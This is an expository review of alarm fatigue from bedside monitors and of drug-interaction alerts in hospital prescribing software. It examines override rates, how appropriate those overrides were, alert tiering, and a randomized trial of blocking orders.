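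Another option is to keep the limit but delay the sound, so that brief changes don't set it off. Using data from the same trial, the researchers estimated that a 15-second delay would have removed about as many alarms as the lower limit, but it would also have delayed the detection of sudden, severe drops in oxygen. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) recorded 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced all of those, but staff can't necessarily ignore an alarm just because it is short.

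### Better equipment and combined programs

Alarms caused by bad equipment are safer to remove, because removing them doesn't require making the alarm limits less sensitive. Albert (2015) led a trial that randomized groups of patients to disposable or reusable electrocardiogram wires. Disposable wires produced 29% fewer alarms for lost signals and disconnected leads, with no adverse outcomes, but they didn't reduce false alarms from movement and other interference. In a before-and-after study by Cvach (2013), alarms fell 46% after daily electrode changes began, but the researchers reported no statistical test.

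Some hospitals made several changes at once. On a children's ward, Dandoy and colleagues (2014) widened alarm limits, added delays, changed electrodes daily and took children off monitors sooner when they no longer needed them. Alarms fell from 180 to 40 per patient per day, and the team reported no missed cases of acute deterioration. Because the ward combined these changes, the study can't show which one caused most of the drop. Unlike the other changes, taking a child off the monitor removes all of that child's alarms, including any useful ones.

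The best patient outcomes came from a hospital that expanded monitoring. Taenzer and colleagues (2010) put oxygen monitors on all patients on a surgical or medical ward, but with wide limits and delays that kept alarms to four per patient per day. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care fell by about half. The improvement may have come from monitoring more patients, since the study didn't compare this system with one that had tighter limits and more alarms. Still, the results suggest that monitoring can be useful without hundreds of alarms a day. Paine and colleagues noted that this study and the trial of disposable wires both had funding or authors from the medical device industry.

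Not every attempt worked. A pilot project in a transplant and cardiac intensive care unit added a ten-second delay to oxygen alarms, turned off several heart-rhythm alarms and lowered the volume of others. Its conclusion is in its title: *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* to improve alarm fatigue. ("In-service" means training for staff on the job.)

### Software that prompts nurses to adjust limits

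Default settings can't suit every patient, as the atrial fibrillation patient in San Francisco showed. In *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018) tested software that offers to change a patient's alarm limits in a 56-bed medical intensive care unit. Drew and colleagues had proposed this kind of remedy.

The software, called Alarm Advisor, tracked alarms for heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure. If staff silenced the same alarm five times in 30 minutes, or if the patient was outside the alarm limit for more than 20% of that time, a window appeared the next time someone pressed "silence" at the bedside. The nurse could change the limit there or close the window. The researchers worried that this extra prompt could itself cause alert fatigue.

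Over two months with the software, the alarms it targeted fell by 4.7% compared with two months before it, from 3.82 to 3.64 per bed per hour. Blood pressure alarms fell most, by 15.9%, while blood oxygen alarms hardly changed. The unit had already lowered its oxygen limit and lengthened the delay about two years earlier, and nurses may not have wanted to go further.

Even the small reduction may not be due to the software. About 70% of the nurses who answered a survey said they rarely or never saw the window. The second period was in winter, when patients were sicker, and sicker patients move less and set off fewer false alarms. There were no alarm-related adverse events in either period. Staff from Philips, which makes the software, were among the authors.

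The researchers asked nurses how often in the past four weeks a patient had needed urgent attention and no one had responded to the alarm, but they did not measure response times. Before the software, 43.9% said "often" or "sometimes", and afterwards 25.0% did. Removing one alarm in 20 seems unlikely to explain this drop, especially since the share of nurses who felt overwhelmed by alarms stayed at about half. Fewer nurses answered the second survey (44, compared with 66), and most participants answered only one of the two. The starting figure may be more useful, because it suggests that nurses on an ordinary, well-studied unit saw missed alarms fairly regularly.

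### Teaching nurses and training filters

One project did measure how nurses responded to alarms, but it tried to change their practice. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* counted a response as effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the patient's signs and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Responding late or silencing an alarm without finding the cause counted as ineffective. With the manual, effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. That is a real improvement if it lasts, though nurses still handled more than half of the alarms ineffectively.

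A more ambitious idea is to use software to select which alarms make a sound. Paine and colleagues hoped for "smart alarms" that would combine several vital signs with the patient's history. A machine-learning filter could do this, but training one requires many alarms already labeled by whether they matter, and having doctors review video of every alarm is too slow.

*Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) uses treatment records instead to label alarms as actionable or non-actionable. A low-oxygen alarm counts as actionable if staff gave certain drugs within 15 minutes or breathing support within 30 minutes. For heart rate and blood pressure alarms, only the drugs count. This method can label huge numbers of alarms, but the labels depend on how well staff responded. If staff ignored an important alarm and gave no treatment, the method would label it non-actionable,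 and a filter trained on that label could learn to silence similar alarms.

Treatment records can also miss simple care that worked. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* found that 67% of the lower-priority oxygen alarms stopped without anyone silencing them. The monitor's archive couldn't show whether these apparent nuisance alarms stopped because the baby recovered without help or because a nurse turned up the oxygen or changed the baby's position.

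## Drug-safety alerts that prescribers override

Unlike hospital monitors, prescribing software logs how people respond to each alert. Researchers have counted these responses since 2000, and in nearly every study prescribers overrode most alerts, continuing with the order despite the warning.

As a doctor, nurse practitioner or other prescriber enters an order, the software compares it with the patient's record (current drugs, allergies, age, test results) and with a database of rules, such as which drugs interact and which doses are safe. If the order breaks a rule, an alert window opens. The prescriber can cancel or change the order, or override the alert, sometimes after choosing a reason from a menu. The only alerts that can't be overridden are hard stops, which block the order.

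### Why the databases warn too much

In the 1990s and 2000s, leading hospitals built their own systems and adjusted them to their patients. In one early randomized trial, medication errors that nobody caught in time fell by 55%. Most alerts now come from vendors and are less tailored to local needs. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a rapid review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, traces this change to a 2009 law that gave hospitals incentives to adopt electronic records. A later stage of the incentive program required hospitals to keep checks for drug interactions and allergies switched on. Few hospitals had such checks, so they needed software that would work anywhere.

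Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had spent years refining the alerts in its own system when it switched to a commercial one in May 2015. The number of alerts rose about fivefold. Many of the new kidney alerts concerned electrolytes such as potassium, and the hospital's researchers considered these alerts clinically insignificant. Experts also disagree on what deserves a warning. *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems* cites earlier studies that found wide disagreement over which interactions are major.

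Many alerts appear because the software lacks facts that the prescriber has. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts for "very severe" interactions at a large teaching hospital, where prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. The software checked for interactions over too long a period and did not account for patient details such as heart readings. One combination, two kinds of blood thinner, produced 49.8% of the alerts. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. In Boston, blood-thinner alerts often appeared when a doctor was replacing one drug with another, because the software still counted the old order as active.

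Allergy alerts can also be unnecessary when the record lists a combination drug, because the patient may have reacted to a different ingredient. In six of the Boston hospital's intensive care units, clinicians overrode 99 alerts for acetaminophen (paracetamol) that exactly matched a recorded allergy. Only 10 of those involved an allergy to acetaminophen alone. The rest involved a combination, such as acetaminophen with the opioid oxycodone.

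Important prescribing errors are also rare. The agency's review cites an estimate that 1.7% of prescriptions from American pharmacies contain an error and about 0.1% contain a clinically important one. In a large study of outpatient care, software raised alerts at a rate of 7.9 per 100 orders. If the 0.1% applied there, only about 1 alert in 80 could have pointed to an important error, even if the software had caught every one. (The true share may be higher, because some prescribers will have corrected an order before it reached a pharmacy.)

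### How often prescribers override

*Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and estimated that physicians override 90% of interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 85% to 95%). O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) estimated 79.8% (73.0% to 86.7%) in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, an unreviewed preprint covering 44 studies. Neither average is a good guide to the rate at a particular hospital, because rates in individual studies ranged from about 55% to 98%.

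The override rate also depends on the type of alert. According to *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, prescribers overrode 82% to 97% of dose alerts, 74% to 97% of kidney alerts, 56% to 96% of interaction alerts and 46% to 95% of drug-allergy alerts. They overrode 2% to 87% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients.

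Some of this variation comes from how researchers count overrides. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports that many physicians backed out of an order after an alert and then entered it again. The researchers counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override. Their previous study had looked only at whether the order changed when the alert appeared, so it would have missed these cases.

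### Why the override rate doesn't measure fatigue

When an alert doesn't apply to the patient, an attentive prescriber and one who has stopped reading alerts will both override it, and their log entries will look the same.

A high override rate can be misleading because many of the overrides may be appropriate. In the Boston intensive care units in 2016 and 2017, clinicians overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts but only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients. Clinicians who had stopped reading alerts altogether would not respond so differently to the two types, although they could have learned to recognize the kidney alerts at a glance. Two pharmacists reviewed a selection of the overrides and judged 87.5% of the kidney overrides appropriate, compared with 14.3% of the 21 overrides of the alerts for older patients.

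An increase in the rate is just as hard to interpret. In the same hospital's intensive care units, clinicians overrode 56.3% of interaction alerts under the old software, between 2009 and 2011, and 91.9% under the new software. The rate could have risen because the new alerts were less relevant, even if clinicians read every one, or because five times as many alerts had worn them out.

Ray, Wilson and colleagues, in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, suggest comparing override rates across alert types. They argue that similar rates would point to fatigue, while different rates may mean that prescribers are misjudging particular alerts. This comparison is useful but not conclusive, because a tired prescriber could still pay more attention to some alerts than others.

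"Will monitor" is among the most common reasons that prescribers select from the menu when they override an alert, but O'Sullivan and colleagues found that such reasons offered little insight into fatigue. A prescriber might choose it because they have a real plan or because it is the quickest way to close the window. In the Boston units, only 18 of 41 orders with an overridden dose alert included an instruction to withhold the drug under some condition, such as low blood pressure.

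### Which overrides were appropriate

Reviewers have to check the patient's chart against written criteria to find out whether a prescriber was right to override an alert. Nanji, Seger and colleagues did this in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2017), using three years of alerts from a 793-bed teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 73.3% of the allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, and about 60% of all overrides were appropriate. In an earlier study of outpatients, Nanji's team reviewed 600 overrides and judged 53% appropriate.

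| Alert type | Outpatients: alerts overridden | Outpatients: overrides appropriate | Inpatients: overrides appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 96.5% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 98% |
| Replace with a drug on the approved list | 85.0% | 57% | 82.5% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 62% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 26.4% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 2.2% |

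Outpatient prescribers overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate. Overriding was nearly always the right decision for allergy alerts but nearly always the wrong one for kidney alerts. A hospital with these results could safely remove many of its allergy alerts, but removing kidney alerts because prescribers override them would be a mistake.

The figures for interaction alerts vary much more. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered the same three years as Nanji's outpatient study and found almost the same override rate, so the two probably used the same records. Yet its reviewers judged 68.2% of the interaction overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in Nanji's. They sampled 496 overrides from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, whose overrides might have been expected to be appropriate less often. Across the studies in the 2020 review, the share of interaction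 overrides judged appropriate ranges from 0% to 95%, although the 0% comes from just 15 overrides.

Reviewers within a study usually agree closely on whether an override was appropriate because they apply the same criteria, but a team with different criteria can reach a very different conclusion. Appropriateness ratings are therefore useful for comparing alert types within one study, but much less useful for comparing hospitals.

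### The harm after inappropriate overrides

The researchers in Boston also looked for adverse drug events, which are injuries from a drug, in 1,636 overrides after which the patient received the drug. They found 16.5 possible or definite events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

This sixfold difference is less certain than it appears. Of the 56 events, 52 were only possible cases, meaning something other than the drug could have caused them. Most of the serious events were a long QT interval, a reading on the heart trace that can precede a dangerous rhythm. The researchers counted a reading above 500 milliseconds as an event whether or not the patient came to other harm. They also considered the patient's QT interval before treatment when judging whether an override was appropriate. Patients who started with a long interval may therefore have been more likely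 both to have an "inappropriate" override and to exceed 500 milliseconds afterwards.

In one case, a clinician overrode an alert and prescribed trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, to a patient already taking the HIV drug ritonavir and the antipsychotic quetiapine. The patient's QT interval had been 535 milliseconds on admission. The patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The reviewers thought the override might have contributed but couldn't be sure.

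Other studies have had similar findings. Villa Zapata and colleagues cite one in which adverse events followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones. But appropriate overrides are much more common, and the Boston rates imply that about three-quarters of the adverse events followed overrides that the pharmacists had judged appropriate.

### Two hospitals with the same override rate

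Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 alerts a month, 50 of them for dangerous orders, and prescribers at each override 900. At Hospital A, prescribers read the alerts and stop 45 of the 50 dangerous orders. They also cancel 55 harmless ones to be safe. At Hospital B, prescribers dismiss nine alerts out of ten without reading them, so they stop only 5 of the dangerous orders.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
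|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Dangerous orders stopped | 45 | 5 |
| Dangerous orders that go through | 5 | 45 |
| Share of overrides that were appropriate | 99.4% | 95% |

Prescribers stop 90% of dangerous orders at Hospital A but only 10% at Hospital B, so nine times as many go through at Hospital B. Even the share of overrides that are appropriate barely differs between the hospitals, because most alerts flag harmless orders and a random override is usually right. To tell the hospitals apart, reviewers need the share of dangerous orders that prescribers stop. Calculating it requires examining accepted alerts as well as overridden ones.

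A hospital can also lower its override rate without becoming safer. If Hospital A switched off 400 of the harmless alerts that its prescribers always override, the rate would fall from 90% to 83%, but the same 5 dangerous orders would go through. The change would save time and might help prescribers concentrate on the remaining alerts, but the lower rate wouldn't be evidence that they were concentrating better.

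### Does workload or repetition make people stop responding?

Ancker and colleagues tested two possible explanations for overrides, overload and desensitization, using records from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centers in and around New York City. From January 2010 to June 2013, these clinicians received 326,203 drug alerts and about 1.27 million clinical reminders, such as a prompt to offer a flu vaccine. They typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders but under 1% of the drug alerts.

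Clinicians with more patients or more visits were no less likely to accept reminders. But the likelihood of acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, so a clinician who received two more per visit than a colleague would accept them about half as often. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

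The pattern was similar for drug alerts and repeats, but it was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Acceptance was already so close to zero that it had little room to fall. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts, more than four times the physicians' rate of 0.2%.

Ancker and colleagues interpreted the results as support for overload, in which uninformative alerts and complex patients make it harder to pick out what matters. Reasoned discounting fits the effect of repeats at least as well, because a doctor who has already decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together learns nothing from the same alert at the next refill. When clinicians had overridden a drug alert once, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for that patient. These overrides could reflect a considered decision that still held, or an automatic habit that *Identifying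 false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns can make clinicians miss a true alert.

Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, which doesn't fit simple overload. The researchers suspected that an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many drugs they took, explained this. Unmeasured differences could also explain other associations in the study, because it compared clinicians with one another without changing anyone's alerts.

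Timing may also matter. The reminders usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's chart. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts at that point because they had opened the chart for something else.

The test of desensitization was much weaker. If repetition dulls people's attention, acceptance of a new alert should start high and then fall. Only six new reminders had enough data to test this, and no drug alerts did. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. But these clinicians already received thousands of alerts a year, so they could have become desensitized to alerts in general beforehand. In an earlier trial that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response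 rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a study fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

### How to measure alert fatigue

In 2026, Ray and colleagues searched 22 systematic reviews of clinical alerts for a usable measure of alert fatigue. Only one review stated a criterion for deciding whether alert fatigue is present. It used the number of alerts, which is a possible cause of fatigue rather than the fatigue itself. Twelve of the reviews reported the number of alerts and ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether overrides were appropriate.

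The researchers propose measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after adjusting for other influences on how people respond. Either accepting or overriding an alert can be appropriate, depending on the patient. Requiring a sustained fall helps to exclude the effects of a busy month or a seasonal rise in workload. The researchers call the idea hypothetical and suggest testing it by checking whether such falls are associated with more irrelevant alerts, overload, distrust or desensitization.

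This would clearly improve on override rates, but someone would have to judge responses against clinical criteria repeatedly, and different criteria could change the result. Many hospitals also have no baseline from before their staff grew tired of alerts. If Hospital B's prescribers were already dismissing nine alerts in ten when measurement began, the hospital would show no decline and would therefore appear to have no fatigue.

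A single rate for all alerts could also give higher scores to prescribers who ignore them. If canceling a harmless order counts as a wrong response, 94% of responses at Hospital A are appropriate. A third hospital whose prescribers overrode every alert would score 95%, even though all 50 dangerous orders would go through. The measure would work better if researchers reported responses to dangerous orders separately.

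### Do interaction alerts help patients?

Reducing alert fatigue is worthwhile only if alerts can prevent harm when people pay attention to them, and there is little evidence that they can. In *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) searched for studies comparing care with and without interaction alerts and found seven randomized trials and one cohort study, with 43,413 patients in total.

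The alerts changed prescribing (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 4.27) but did not clearly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. The odds of a harmful interaction were 14% lower with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from 44% lower to 34% higher. Deaths were rare in both groups, at 0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without, and the difference could easily be due to chance. In one study, patients with alerts left the hospital three hours sooner, a difference Holbrook and colleagues considered minor and possibly irrelevant.

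The interval includes both a worthwhile benefit and some harm, so these results don't show that interaction alerts are useless. They also don't show whether the problem is that prescribers ignore good alerts or that too few alerts are good. Most of the research doesn't address whether alerts help patients. Only five of the 44 studies in the review by O'Sullivan and colleagues measured patient outcomes.

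The evidence is more favorable for prescribing software as a whole. The agency's review found moderate-strength evidence that electronic ordering with built-in checks reduces medication errors, and low-strength evidence that it reduces adverse drug events. But many of those studies compared the software with usual care or paper prescribing, so they can't separate the effect of the alerts from that of replacing paper. Most also lacked a control group. One estimate rated moderate-certainty in the review comes from two studies with 88 participants, and its interval ranges from 69% lower odds of an error to 79% higher odds.

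The evidence for better alerts is somewhat stronger. In two studies with 630 participants, improved systems lowered the odds of a medication error by 15% compared with standard ones (confidence interval 3% to 26%).

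## Ranking drug alerts by severity and blocking dangerous orders

A hospital that wants prescribers to read its alerts can sort them by risk and interrupt prescribers only for the most serious ones. This is called tiering. A typical scheme for drug interactions has three tiers. In the top tier, the software blocks the order. In the middle tier, a window interrupts the prescriber, who must change the order or give a reason for continuing. In the lowest tier, a message appears, but the prescriber can continue without responding.

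In 2012, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston sorted drug interaction alerts into three tiers, according to *High-priority and low-priority drug-drug interactions* (Cornu, Phansalkar and colleagues, 2018). Its software blocked orders for the gout drug febuxostat if the patient was taking azathioprine, which suppresses the immune system. Combining the heart drug quinidine with the opioid methadone set off an alert that the prescriber could override. Combining disopyramide, another heart drug, with the antipsychotic chlorpromazine produced only a message.

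Rating an alert as severe may do little by itself to prevent overrides. In a study of 229,663 outpatient alerts, clinicians overrode 89.6% of the high-severity alerts and 92.9% of the low-severity ones. Tiering also changes what the prescriber has to do.

### A hospital with tiers and a hospital without them

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centers that used the same service to check for drug interactions. One displayed alerts in tiers by severity and the other didn't. The study analyzed 71,350 alerts from February 2004 to February 2005.

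| Severity of interaction | Alerts accepted, tiered hospital | Alerts accepted, untiered hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderate | 29% | 10% |
| All alerts | 29% | 10% |

The tiered hospital blocked orders that triggered severe alerts, so its 100% acceptance rate doesn't show whether prescribers were paying attention. The untiered hospital's 34% rate is more informative, because prescribers there accepted severe alerts more than three times as often as moderate ones. This suggests that at least some of them were still reading the alerts.

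The moderate alerts are the better test of tiering because prescribers at both hospitals could override them. The same service checked both hospitals' orders, so these alerts should have been about equally relevant, yet prescribers accepted them nearly three times as often at the tiered hospital. A slide summarizing the comparison, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, suggests that prescribers there had less alert fatigue because fewer alerts interrupted them.

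That explanation is plausible, but comparing two hospitals can't establish it. The hospitals also differed in their prescribers, patients and ordering software, any of which could affect how often people accept an alert. Paterno and colleagues did not follow one hospital before and after it introduced tiers.

Later studies also suggest that tiering helps, but the evidence is not conclusive. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* (2022), a review of 60 articles, lists three studies that measured the effect of tiering. In all three, acceptance was higher with tiering or with greater severity. The largest effect was at a hospital where acceptance at the time of prescribing quadrupled. But that hospital had also changed how alerts looked, tailored them and adjusted how long the software kept checking each drug for interactions, so tiering may explain only part of the increase.

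### A trial that blocked the order

Blocking an order gets around alert fatigue because the prescriber can't dismiss the alert out of habit. But it also takes the decision away from someone who may have information about the patient that the software lacks. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe their team's randomized trial of order blocking at two Philadelphia hospitals.

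The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Strom told Penn Medicine, the university's health system, that this was one of very few interactions "that have been shown to matter". That made the pair a good candidate for blocking.

The researchers assigned 985 clinicians to the new alert and 986 to standard practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the risk. The new alert was a "nearly hard stop", with a message that prescribing the drugs together was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. To order both drugs, a clinician had to call the pharmacy or enter one specific reason, which was preventing a type of pneumonia that affects people with weak immune systems. Clinicians entered that reason for only seven alerts.

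The alert appeared 194 times. After 57% of these alerts, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, which was the response the researchers wanted. In the control group, the software recorded 148 orders that would have triggered the alert, and clinicians did not reorder after 13.5% of them. Strom and Schinnar describe clinicians with the new alert as 88% less likely to reorder, but 88% is the reduction in the odds. Reordering fell by about half, from 86.5% of cases to 43%.

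The ten-minute limit probably makes the pharmacists look less effective than they were. If a pharmacist called after half an hour and the doctor then canceled the order, that would still have counted as a failure. The measure also doesn't show how many patients ended up taking both drugs, or how many bled.

The desired response was most common in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end. So even a block may lose some of its effect as clinicians learn to get around it.

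The trial began in August 2006 and was due to last seven months, but the university's ethics board ended it early because four patients in the alert group got treatment late or not at all. One got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient who needed it to prevent infection never got it. Two others got warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. The researchers found no infections or clots caused by the late or missed treatment.

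Before the trial, the same board had questioned whether it was ethical to deny the control group an alert that seemed certain to work.

The trial included nearly 2,000 clinicians, but the alert appeared for only 52 patients. Four of them, about one in 13, had a treatment problem. The software could recognize only one of the rule's exceptions. About 300 patients a year at the two hospitals received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

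Whether a block is worthwhile depends on how common such exceptions are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one blocked order in ten is necessary, the block does more good than harm only when the average wrong order would do more than one-ninth as much harm as delaying a necessary one. Strom and Schinnar couldn't make this comparison because they hadn't measured the harm from patients taking both drugs, and they concluded that it wasn't clear whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

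The trial gives hospitals a strong reason to reserve hard stops for drug combinations that almost no patient needs. If a hospital also blocks other dangerous combinations, prescribers need a quick way to get an exception, but if getting one is very quick, the block becomes an ordinary alert again.

### Other designs, and sending alerts to pharmacists

Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles to find out which alert designs prescribers accept most often. They left out hard stops because they wanted to know how prescribers respond when free to choose. An alert counted as accepted only if the prescriber changed the prescription.

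The most common alternatives to a plain pop-up were tiering alerts by severity, adding buttons for common corrections (such as lowering the dose) and requiring a reason to override. None of these clearly raised acceptance. Only matching alerts to people's roles seemed to help, which mostly meant sending some alerts to pharmacists, who then advised the prescriber.

In the review's main statistical comparison, which is broader, prescribers accepted 39% of pop-ups that interrupted them and 62% of advice that reached them in other ways. The 62% figure comes from only seven studies. In four of them, alerts went to pharmacists, on matters such as antibiotics and doses for patients with poor kidney function. In two, advice was sent by fax or mail, and in one, prescribers could start the check themselves.

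The failure to find a benefit from tiering doesn't contradict Paterno and colleagues. Hussain and colleagues compared hospitals that differed in many other ways, and they had too few studies to test each feature reliably. They also had to set aside nearly half the results because researchers had measured acceptance differently. Some counted only clicks in the alert window, while others searched the patient's chart for later changes. In three studies that used both methods, the chart search gave rates about twice as high. In one, acceptance was 18% by clicks and 47% by chart search.

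Hussain and colleagues offer several reasons why advice from a pharmacist might work better. A pharmacist can be more polite than a pop-up in red capitals, and doctors already consult pharmacists about drugs. Pharmacists also discard irrelevant alerts before contacting anyone. This last reason seems the most important, because the interruptions that do reach the doctor are much more likely to matter.

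But someone still has to read the irrelevant alerts. The 2022 review includes a study in which pharmacists accepted 4.9% of interaction alerts, and 15.6% after their hospital switched some off. The system produced about 2.4 million alerts over three years. Pharmacists who get that many can presumably tire of them just as doctors do, so a hospital that redirects alerts to pharmacists also has to send fewer of them or give pharmacists enough time to check them.

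### Who decides which interactions are serious

Tiering works only as well as its severity rankings, which hospitals can buy from a commercial database, write themselves or take from a national list. In *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels* (Parke, Santiago and colleagues, 2015), an expert panel at one medical center reviewed the 201 most frequent drug interaction alerts and lowered the severity of 99, though a different panel might have chosen differently.

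Cornu and colleagues examined how five record systems in four countries handled 15 types of drug interaction that an expert group had said should always produce a high-severity warning. The two systems in Boston had alerts for all 15. The systems in Birmingham, England, and Seoul each had 11, and the one in Brussels had 9. Boston's hospital system blocked at least some drug pairs in 11 of the types, and Birmingham's did so in 5. The systems in Brussels and Seoul didn't block any.

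The systems differed even more on individual drug pairs. The Brussels database rated the antibiotic rifampin with the HIV drug atazanavir as contraindicated, its most serious level, but in Boston the same pair produced only a message. Birmingham blocked the heart drug amiodarone with the malaria drug chloroquine, a combination the Brussels database placed at the fifth of its six levels, meaning precautionary monitoring.

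Rankings also change over time. In 2009, Boston's outpatient system showed only a message when a prescriber ordered the cholesterol drug simvastatin with the antifungal ketoconazole. By the end of 2011, it blocked the combination.

There was more agreement about which interactions don't deserve an interruption. Experts had placed 33 types of interaction on a low-priority list. Only the Boston systems had active alerts for any of them. Those alerts covered three types, and most didn't interrupt anyone. But these lists cover only the extremes, so a hospital must still rank the many interactions in between.

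A serious-sounding rating may not mean that a prescriber should avoid the combination. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (2026) ran the same 130 prescriptions through three databases. One rated 343 interactions as major, or 45% of those it found, while another rated 64 as major, or 5.5%. A hospital that blocked every major interaction would therefore block more than five times as many with the first database as with the second.

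But only 30 of all the interactions the first database found came with advice to avoid the combination, so at least 313 of the "major" ones came with milder advice, such as monitoring the patient or adjusting the dose. A hospital that blocked every "major" interaction would mostly be blocking orders that were manageable according to its own database. The recommended action is probably a better guide to what to block than the severity rating.

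Broad categories cause a similar problem. The 15 high-priority types covered 742 drug pairs, and some pairs are much more dangerous than others. Across the five systems, prescribers overrode 57% to 83% of the interruptive alerts for these types. In four systems, most overrides were for statins combined with drugs that slow their breakdown. Cornu and colleagues didn't review whether these overrides were appropriate, so the overrides don't prove that the category is too broad.

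### What a low ranking can cost

If a hospital puts a dangerous interaction in the lowest tier, prescribers may never look at the message. They may also assume the order is safe because no alert interrupted them. Meyer's work on warnings describes this kind of misplaced reliance.

Whether tiering is worth this risk depends on how well prescribers were responding before. The two hypothetical hospitals from the discussion of override rates each have 1,000 alerts a month, 50 of them for dangerous orders. If each hospital moves 800 alerts to the lowest tier and mistakenly includes 10 of the dangerous ones, those 10 orders go through. Of the remaining 200 alerts, 40 are for dangerous orders, so the share for dangerous orders rises from 5% to 20%.

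Hospital B's prescribers had been stopping only 5 dangerous orders. If they now stop half of the 40 that still trigger interrupting alerts, tiering raises that number to 20. Hospital A's prescribers were already stopping 45 of the 50, so the hospital will stop fewer than before even if they catch all 40. Tiering can therefore make a hospital less safe if its staff still read their alerts, although it would save them time.

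Another hospital in the 2022 review turned off its "intermediate" interaction alerts and may have lost some useful warnings. Acceptance rose from 2.1% to 3.9%, but the number of alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461, so prescribers accepted roughly 400 alerts before the change and 170 after it. If the two periods were equally long, prescribers changed far fewer orders in response to alerts. Some of the changes they no longer made may have been unnecessary.

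Hussain and colleagues note that safety concerns and pressure from patient safety groups often make it hard for hospitals to justify switching alerts off. Moving an alert to a low-severity tier is easier to defend than removing it, because the information stays on the screen.

### Using the patient's own data

A drug pair gets the same severity ranking for every patient. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, reviewers judged that only 1 in 11 alerts justified action before the patient's next regular visit. For the rest, either someone was already dealing with the problem or the alert wasn't relevant to that patient's care. Among alerts recommending a dose change, about 1 in 50 justified action.

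Software that checked the patient's record could remove some of these alerts without ranking the interaction low for every patient. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a review of 69 studies, found that alerts combining a drug order with laboratory results improved prescribing in 9 of 11 studies, compared with 5 of 10 for interaction alerts.

This apparent advantage for patient data disappears in the randomized trials, where each kind of alert helped in two out of three. One of the two successes for interaction alerts was the Philadelphia trial that the ethics board stopped. The other was a Dutch trial by Bakker and colleagues, in which alerts reduced high-risk drug combinations and shortened stays in intensive care. Counting successes also ignores the size of the benefit, and most of the nonrandomized studies were before-and-after comparisons that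 didn't account for seasonal changes.

The 2025 review found more encouraging results for the lowest tier, alerts that don't interrupt anyone. All four studies of these alerts found better prescribing, though none was randomized. One of them, which used laboratory results to guide doses for patients with poor kidney function, also found that fewer patients developed kidney problems.

Test results can prevent unnecessary interruptions if the system uses them to decide whether an alert should appear, but not if it only displays them inside the alert. In a randomized trial that the 2022 review describes, prescribers accepted fewer alerts when the alerts showed potassium levels. Some may have seen a normal result and sensibly continued with the order, but the alert had already interrupted them.

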